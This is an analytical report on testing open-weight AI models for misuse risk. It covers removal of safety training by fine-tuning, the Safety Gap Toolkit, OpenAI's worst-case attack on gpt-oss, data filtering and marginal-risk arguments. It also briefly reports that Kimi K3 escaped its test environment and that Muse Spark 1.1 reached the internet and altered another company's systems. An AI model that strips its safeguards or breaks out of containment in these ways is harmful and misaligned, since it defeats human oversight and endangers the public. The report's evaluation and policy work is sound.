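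In 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this is a mistake.

A common argument for leaving open models out of safety reviews is that reviewing their safeguards is pointless, because bad actors can remove them, sometimes in minutes, and will then be using a different model from the one that passed. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer.

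MacCarthy's first reply is that closed models can also lose their safety features, through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on a model's outputs), so the fact that these features can be removed is no reason to leave them out. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because distillation produces a new model and leaves the original's safeguards in place. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can also watch what customers do and cut them off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

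His other reply, that ordinary use of open models carries risks even with no bad actor involved, is much better. The open model Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, according to security researchers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the outside testing company had misconfigured it, and then altered another company's internal systems. An open model could do the same on a customer's network even if the customer had removed no safeguards. A review of the unmodified weights can catch problems like these.

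The removability argument shows that a review of the safeguards is not enough, but it doesn't show that the review is useless. Someone who accepts the argument should ask the government to add a test with the safeguards removed. MacCarthy goes further and wants a ban on models that fail, enforced through platforms such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He concedes that the ban couldn't be enforced at offshore facilities without international cooperation, particularly with China.

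### Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

In 2026, Meta treated a hosted service and a set of downloadable weights as different things. In April it launched Muse Spark as the closed model behind Meta AI, its consumer assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives two verdicts on chemical and biological risk. Without mitigations, Meta judged that Muse Spark met the "high risk" threshold of its safety framework, because the company could not rule out that a public deployment would materially contribute to the threats the framework describes. With the safeguards in Meta AI, it judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", the level the framework requires for a launch.

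Those safeguards include refusals on dangerous topics, tools to detect and deter people who keep trying, and long-term monitoring of possible threat actors. A downloaded copy would lose the detection and monitoring, so the April verdict could not have covered an open release. Meta kept the weights closed.

The scorecard in the April report also mixes configurations. Meta ran the dangerous-capability tests and most of the others on the model by itself, but it ran the refusal tests marked with an asterisk on the deployed system. In that system, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests on the biology test BioTIER and 99.4% on a test about chemical agents. The scorecard doesn't show how often the weights alone would refuse the same requests.

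In one test, Meta reports that attacks seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against its Meta AI service. The service's extra layers stopped only about one in eleven of the attacks that would have succeeded, a far smaller share than DeepSeek's filter stopped for R1. The weights were therefore nearly as safe as the service on this test, but it covers only one kind of misuse, and the gap could be quite different for biology, where Meta relied most on its mitigations. The model alone did much worse against an attacker who adapted over several turns, with 44.6% of those attacks succeeding on a broader set of forbidden requests.

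By July, the mitigations had to address more risks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says that, before mitigations, the company could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology.

Then in October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which builds on version 1.2 from August and differs from the April model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch software, says that Meta had given the model additional safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is a clear admission that a model suited to a guarded service may not be ready for release without guardrails.

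Meta writes that Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release and that the results show strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. The announcement gives no safety figures and does not describe the configurations Meta tested. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", but that report apparently had not come out by early December.

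The missing report matters because of how Meta defines its threshold. In the July report, Meta ties "high risk" to a model's capabilities, while refusal training mostly changes which requests it answers. Meta could not rule out that version 1.1 was high risk before mitigations, and Muse Spark Open comes from a later version. Meta may have cleared the open model because harder tests showed that it lacked the capability, or because the extra training removed some of the knowledge. Meta also uses a new name for its framework, so the thresholds may have changed. Or it may have counted the refusals trained into the weights as a mitigation, in which case the clearance covers only use of the unmodified weights.

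That last possibility would put Meta at odds with another American developer. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, written after the company released its Inkling models, states that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. Users of Muse Spark Open have the tools to change its refusals, because PyTorch's training software supported the model from the day it was released.

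### gpt-oss-safeguard tested as a chatbot

OpenAI faced a smaller version of the problem in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models trained further to label text under a written policy. OpenAI recommends using them for that job and advises against using them as chatbots, but it tested them as chatbots because the models are open and somebody could use them that way.

The table below turns OpenAI's scores on its harder benchmark, which imitates real conversations, into the share of answers that were unsafe.

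| Kind of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 5.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 9.0% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Threatening hate | 10.2% | 17.2% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| Violent crime | 18.3% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 34.3% |
| Personal data | 11.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Sexual content about minors | 3.3% | 5.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% |

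At both sizes, the guard was worse than the ordinary chat model in nine of the benchmark's 11 categories. OpenAI describes the guards as generally on par with the chat models, with "some minor degradations". That seems generous for the larger guard's answers to people who say they intend to harm themselves. It scored 0.864 there, compared with the chat model's 0.950, and gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers. On known jailbreaks, the larger guard did slightly better than its chat counterpart and the smaller one slightly worse.

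Further training for a harmless purpose had evidently weakened some of the refusals, and OpenAI's earlier scores for gpt-oss would not have shown this. OpenAI did reuse one earlier result without a new test, its estimate of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in the worst case. It reasoned that the estimate still applied because the guards' training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is more defensible than reusing the refusal scores, since a model is unlikely to learn virology from labelling content. But the argument covers only the model's knowledge, and the table shows that the same training changed its behaviour.

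The chatbot test is useful to people who use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot against OpenAI's advice. Few developers publish test results for uses they advise against. The test does not measure how well the model works as a guard.

### The wording that each test supports

The table lists the strongest claim a developer can make from each kind of test if it also publishes its prompts or describes them well.

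| What the developer tested | What it can claim |
| --- | --- |
| Hosted service | On this date, users of this service got answers that broke our policy at this rate on these prompts. |
| Guarded system | Deployers who run this version of the model with this guard, cutoff, template and system prompt can expect about this rate on similar prompts. |
| Raw weights with the template | People who run the model unmodified, in its own format and without a guard, can expect about this rate on similar prompts. A guard will not raise it. |
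| Raw weights in a use the developer advises against | People who use the unmodified model in this way can expect about this rate on similar prompts. |

None of these sentences covers the case where someone changes the weights. By this standard, Meta's April report supports the claim that Muse Spark posed moderate or lower risk inside Meta AI, with Meta monitoring its use. For Muse Spark Open, the October announcement supports only the claim that the model passed Meta's own thresholds when Meta tested it in a configuration that the announcement does not specify.

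## Evaluations that assume the safeguards have been removed

A raw-weights test provides an upper bound only as long as nobody changes the weights. Refusals come from training, and more training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who reversed the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat for under $200 of computing.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Hosting sites can take down a harmful copy, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can find it elsewhere. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Researchers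 have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous subjects in a way that survives retraining, but the best methods withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining.

Claims that safeguards are more resistant to tampering need outside testing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns that such safeguards are very hard to evaluate and can easily look more durable than they are. Many open-weight models are released without such claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists the weights of GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

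If an attacker can push any model's refusal rate close to zero, testers can't use that rate to tell a dangerous release from a harmless one. They have to remove the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for this kind of test. They work at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The software removes a model's safeguards by established methods, and tests the model before and after on three things:

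- *Compliance* is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. The set has 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another language model judges the replies.
- *Dangerous knowledge* is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves. The software records which answer letter the model rates most likely, so a refusal can't hide what the model has learned.
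- *General ability* is the quality of the model's answers to 100 trivia questions. A drop would mean that removing the safeguards had damaged the model.

Two formulas combine the first two measures:

- Effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy
- Safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

The researchers tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Meta's safety training had evidently made the models answer less often without reducing their knowledge.

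The table applies the formulas to the smallest and largest Llama models. Both models' compliance rates are simplified from the real results to 5% before the safeguards are removed and 95% after.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 2.8% | 52.3% | 49.5 points |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 4.3% | 80.8% | 76.5 points |

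With their safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally safe. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant with size while the safeguards were on, and rose with size once they were off, so the gap widened. It did so in both families. (One model, Llama 3.3 70B, complied much more often than its relatives even before anyone modified it.)

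The gap probably grows more steeply than these numbers suggest. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. After the usual correction for guessing, the smallest Llama scores about 40% and the largest about 80%, so the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest instead of growing by about half.

Removing the safeguards doesn't necessarily make the model worse. One method lowered the quality of trivia answers by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another had almost no effect on quality.

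The study covers only two model families from 2024, both with ordinary refusal training, and models built to resist tampering might have a smaller gap. The researchers' hardware could not run the toolkit on the 405-billion-parameter model, so they modified a compressed copy separately, using fewer methods. The product of compliance and accuracy is only a proxy for danger. It assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones on the same subject, and it overstates the danger if the model answers them less accurately. Correct answers to multiple-choice biology questions are also weak evidence that a model could help somebody in a laboratory.

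### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The toolkit measures the capabilities a model already has, but an attacker with money could add more through further training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how much such training could increase its capabilities (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They criticise earlier release evaluations, including Meta's for Llama 3, for testing only the released version of a model.

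OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They published only an outline of the procedure.

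The team first produced a version with a refusal rate near zero and found that it could keep its general abilities. It then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a command line. It compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get from the hosted model with jailbreaks.

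OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a threshold in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with o3.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
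| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

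On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' baseline of 20%. The zero correctly describes the released model's behaviour but does not measure what the model had learned. The modified model fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on all the tests. In simulated networks, which require a model to chain several steps together, every model scored zero without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking skill. For example, it mismanaged time, misused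 tools and gave up on promising approaches.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could perhaps make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and, according to OpenAI, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

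This is much better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate, but "worst case" is too strong a term. The test shows what one team managed, and a better attack could get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple software around the model and did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

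They also lacked the capacity to give the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison is between a gpt-oss that experts had pushed towards its limit and rivals without that training. This underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals, and so exaggerates any lead gpt-oss has over them.

### What has come out since August 2025

The gpt-oss weights have not changed, but newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark Open are much more capable. The Japanese trade report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (@IT, 2026) also covers Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It places Kimi K3, from July 2026, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on a general capability index.

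OpenAI's conclusion can't be applied to any of these models. Weakness at running long tasks limited gpt-oss in cybersecurity, and developers have worked hard to improve that ability. A newer model might therefore gain far more from the same hostile training, or need much less of it.

OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones. If biology follows that pattern, some open-weight model would have reached a similar level by about July 2026. The lag varies between capabilities, so only a test could confirm this. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

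A model's size offers some protection. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips. Few people own that much hardware, and retraining the model generally takes more. But attackers can rent computing power, and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small is small enough to fit on a single high-end chip.

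### How common these tests are

Few developers seem to evaluate their open-weight models in a way that fits the risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper from May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss the risk factors that come with open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

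Such a review presumably depends on what developers disclose, so some may do more testing than it shows. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, noted that Meta said it had evaluated its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but published neither methods nor results. They saw no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested models with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek's later tests of R1 also used unmodified weights. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still described tests of hostile retraining as uncommon, and added that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

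### Filtering the training data

In the toolkit's formula, a guard model or refusal training lowers compliance. Once someone has removed those safeguards, compliance is close to 100% for every model, so models differ only in the second factor, accuracy. A developer who wants protection that survives this removal has to reduce the model's capabilities. The table shows two invented models, each with 95% compliance after modification.

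| Model | Refusals as released | Accuracy on dangerous subjects | Effective capability as released | Effective capability after modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 80% | 0.8% | 76% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 16% | 38% |

Model A scores much higher than the other model on a refusal benchmark but is more dangerous to release. A deployer who controls the software would still prefer A because it answers far fewer dangerous requests while its safeguards are on.

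The most direct way to lower accuracy is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. This leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, which an attacker has to fill by finding the missing material and training the model on it.

The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that the filtered model resisted hostile retraining more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. The institute's researchers rate data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits with full access to the weights, which allow worst-case testing. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly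 describes careful curation and filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

gpt-oss is the awkward case. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in its training text. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs similarly on general benchmarks and had about twice as much biology-related training data. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The reduction seems to have made little difference.

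Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that the developer of gpt-oss adopted some of these protective techniques and that modified versions of the model stayed below the High threshold. Both statements are true, but they don't show that the filter kept the model below the threshold.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Halving the number of biology documents in the training data is very different from removing every document on a dangerous subject, since a fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in five hundred. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They also complain that model cards often leave out how much data developers removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

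Studies so far suggest that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when developers remove text on whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering works less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether developers should filter out hacking knowledge, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and removing it would also make the model less useful to security teams.

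Filtering has its own drawbacks. The system from the UK collaboration used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Developers may not discover mistakes until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Filters also have to work in every language on the internet.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their modified model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. With a browser, a model can look up and reason about facts it never learned in training. Filtering training data is therefore probably less effective against someone running an agent with internet access than against someone who relies on the weights alone. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) called filtering more robust than other methods but still judged technical protections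 for open-weight models immature.

### Objections to worst-case tests

The first objection to these evaluations is that they are expensive. OpenAI planned for an attacker with millions of dollars to spend and had its own training system available. A start-up releasing a small model has neither that much money nor such a system. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan et al., 2026) proposes matching the burden of an evaluation to the risk it assesses. Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author of the paper, counts computing, development effort and disruption to deployment among those burdens.

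This is a good reason to use different tests for different models, but it doesn't do much to justify the developers of the largest models skipping the test. The Safety Gap Toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight high-end graphics processors. A company that could afford to train a much larger model can also afford a short test of a modified copy. For small models with little dangerous knowledge, a quiz like the toolkit's may be enough to show that no further testing is needed.

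Outside testers have a harder time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that there are thousands of open-weight models and that retraining each one would take a great deal of computing. Platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules. These platforms could reasonably test the original releases thoroughly and use checks that need less computing for derived models.

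A second objection is that hardly anyone resembles the attacker OpenAI imagined. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice probably has, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A result from a team of specialists may therefore overstate what a typical person misusing the model could achieve.

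This objection is much stronger against the second part of OpenAI's test than against the first. Training a model to be better at biology takes data, money and skill. Removing refusals only has to be done once, because whoever does it can upload the result, and Hugging Face already lists thousands of such copies. For someone who downloads one, a test with the refusals removed fairly represents ordinary use. This makes OpenAI's separate results for the version without refusals useful, and other developers should also report the two stages separately.

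The skill barrier may also be falling. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the need for expertise in retraining models is a fragile obstacle when the industry is trying to automate AI research. An attacker with an agent that can do the engineering would be limited mostly by the cost of computing.

A worst-case test reveals very little about ordinary use. Once evaluators have removed a model's refusals, they can't measure whether the released version refuses when it should. The UK AI Security Institute considers removable safeguards useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that other developers can build into products. A release therefore needs tests both with and without its safeguards.

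## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

A test with the safeguards removed measures what a new model could do for an attacker, but not how much of that help the attacker could already get elsewhere. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another may change very little. Marginal risk is the size of that change:

- Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

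Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously attempt some kind of attack, and 10 succeed with the tools they have. If 11 of them would succeed after a release, its marginal risk is one more successful attack a year, plus any by people who would not otherwise have tried. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute numbers like these over percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

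The difference between the raw weights and the guarded system compares two ways of running a released model, whereas marginal risk compares releasing the model with not releasing it. A small model might break its policy on 50% of adversarial prompts without a guard and 5% with one, and still have almost no marginal risk because a search engine offers the same information. A much more capable model might refuse so reliably that a guard hardly changes its score, but its marginal risk could still be large because someone can train the refusals away.

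### How the idea spread

The usual starting point is a position paper from February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They propose a six-step analysis:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
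2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, without calling them wrong.

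They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person with far less skill than Photoshop required, and many of these generators could run on a phone. The method therefore doesn't always favour release. The assessment of software flaws is nearly three years old, and open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 now do substantial offensive cyber work, so somebody should redo it.

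The US government adopted the idea within months, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce.) Most of the companies and groups that commented, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, supported the approach. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

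- Open weights make the risk greater than closed weights would.
- The risk is greater than the one from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should monitor them and keep the option of restricting them later. It also warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

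In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate the risks of openness, but added that most research did not measure it. This seems to have changed little. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, makes the same criticism of current evaluations, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as still unclear. Timing is part of the difficulty. NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that could justify holding back a model may arrive only after its release.

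### The argument from existing alternatives

Developers can use marginal risk to argue that they need not withhold a model just because anyone can run it without its guard model. On this argument, people with harmful aims will drop the guard, but they can already run comparable models without one, so the release adds little to what they can do.

Attackers who run their own copy of the model will mostly drop the guard, though a customer using a pharmacy's assistant can't. But a developer who accepts this can't use the guarded system's score anywhere else in the argument. The relevant score is for the raw weights, or better, for modified weights.

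Whether comparable models exist is a harder question, which depends on capability. An older model that never refuses is a poor substitute if it gets the chemistry wrong. Developers also tend to advertise their models as more capable than the rest. Meta announced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, and to the extent that this is true, comparable open-weight models have to come from China.

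Even if an equally capable model is available, the release may still add risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a closely related argument, that a company can weaken its safeguards without raising total risk if a rival's similar model has weaker ones. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London. For misuse, they identify three conditions under which the total would stay the same:

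- *Awareness.* Bad actors know about the other model. They may not, and may use a famous model instead of a more dangerous obscure one.
- *Low switching costs.* They can move to the other model easily. Williams and colleagues think this is usually true, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult.
- *No complementarities.* Having both models is no better than having one. They consider this unlikely, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

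A well-documented release from a well-known company could fail on the first two. It might give a capability to people who had never heard of the equivalent model or couldn't get it to run.

The argument also covers only misuse. Accidents depend on how many people use a model, and a similar model elsewhere doesn't protect those users. If a million new users run a model that sometimes gives bad answers about suicide, some of those answers will reach people in danger. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and together carry nearly 2%.

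### OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is probably the best-documented use of the argument. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues, whose tests included retraining the model for malicious use, write that OpenAI gave more weight than in its earlier releases to "differential harm", meaning the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. They say it did so because it could do little after the model was published.

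In their most closely matched comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested the released gpt-oss, without a web browser, against rival open-weight models as released by their developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

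This is a much better argument than one based on refusal rates, because it compares capabilities without involving a guard model. Its weakness is that the rivals did not get the same hostile retraining as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reply that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher really was more capable. They are right, and for a release decision the comparison errs mostly on the side of caution. But a later developer who used the rivals' scores as a baseline would set it too low and overestimate how much capability the next release adds.

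Benchmark scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion. If the two were equally good at biology, gpt-oss-120b would still add risk, because many more people can afford to run it.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach relies on a moving target and on the company's own framework, without outside oversight. They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The complaint about oversight seems fair, but the one about a moving target is only partly right, since OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against the High threshold in its risk policy, which doesn't depend on what rivals have released. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that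 a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any single clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Meta's trials with Llama 3

An uplift trial measures marginal risk more directly. Some people attempt a task with the model, and others, or the same people at another time, attempt the task without it. Meta ran two such trials for Llama 3 and described them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

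In the first, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate experience in science or operations. The control teams could use the internet, and the rest could also use Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, whether Meta analyzed the results together or separately by model size and type of weapon.

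In the second trial, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them novices and half experts in offensive security, attempted a simulated cyberattack using only the internet. They then attempted another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group improved significantly. Because everyone used the model on the second attempt, practice should have made it look more helpful than it was, which makes the lack of improvement somewhat more convincing. But each group had only 31 people, and a before-and-after comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement is at least about half a standard deviation.

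These trials compare the model with the internet, so their test of the claim that a release adds little risk doesn't depend on assumptions about rival models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two other studies from early 2024 that also found no significant advantage over internet access for planning biological attacks. But studies of planning don't show whether people could carry out an attack. Wallace and colleagues' criticism that Meta studied only the released version of Llama 3 also applies here. If the model refused some questions, participants might have got more help from a modified copy. The trials support Meta's decision to release Llama 3 in 2024, but they are weak evidence about any open-weight model released in 2026, because the models have improved so much.

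### A matched comparison

Most release evaluations include violation rates but no uplift trial, so developers are likely to compare violation rates. Suppose a new model breaks its policy on 1.4% of adversarial prompts with its guard and 10% without it, as in the earlier Llama Guard example. An existing open-weight model without a guard does so on 12% of the same prompts. If the same guard also blocked 86% of the existing model's violations, its rate with the guard would be about 1.7%.

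| Existing model | New model | Apparent effect of the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without guard, 12% | Without guard, 10% | 2 points safer |
| With guard, 1.7% | With guard, 1.4% | 0.3 points safer |
| Without guard, 12% | With guard, 1.4% | 10.6 points safer |
| With guard, 1.7% | Without guard, 10% | 8.3 points more dangerous |

Only the top two rows compare models under the same conditions. Developers may be tempted to use the third row because they have guarded scores for their own models and can easily test a rival's weights without a guard. This would let a developer claim 88% fewer violations than the existing model, but the reduction is 17% when both models are tested without guards. A critic could make the opposite mistake with the last row.

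For someone who intends misuse and would run either model without a guard, the 2-point difference is the relevant one of the four. Even so, it only measures how often the models answer. Suppose the existing model gets 40% of dangerous technical questions right and the new one 60%. Treating the violation rate as the compliance rate, the formula from the Safety Gap Toolkit (compliance × accuracy) gives:

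| Configuration | Existing model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without guard | 12% × 40% = 4.8% | 10% × 60% = 6.0% |
| Refusals removed, 95% compliance | 95% × 40% = 38% | 95% × 60% = 57% |

The new model refuses slightly more often but still answers more dangerous questions correctly. With the refusals removed, it leads by 19 points. Readers could not infer this lead from either the 2-point or the 10.6-point difference.

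A person who can use either model will choose the better one. For that person, the release adds the difference in capability if the new model is better, and roughly nothing if it is worse (ignoring any benefit from combining them). The strength of the guard doesn't affect this result.

### Ten small steps

Comparing each release with the models already available is well known to miss risk that builds up over many releases. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempted attacks a year, 10 succeeded before any of the models existed. If ten releases follow, each slightly better than the last, and each adds one successful attack a year, the total doubles to 20 a year, although each comparison shows an increase of only one.

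| Releases so far | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

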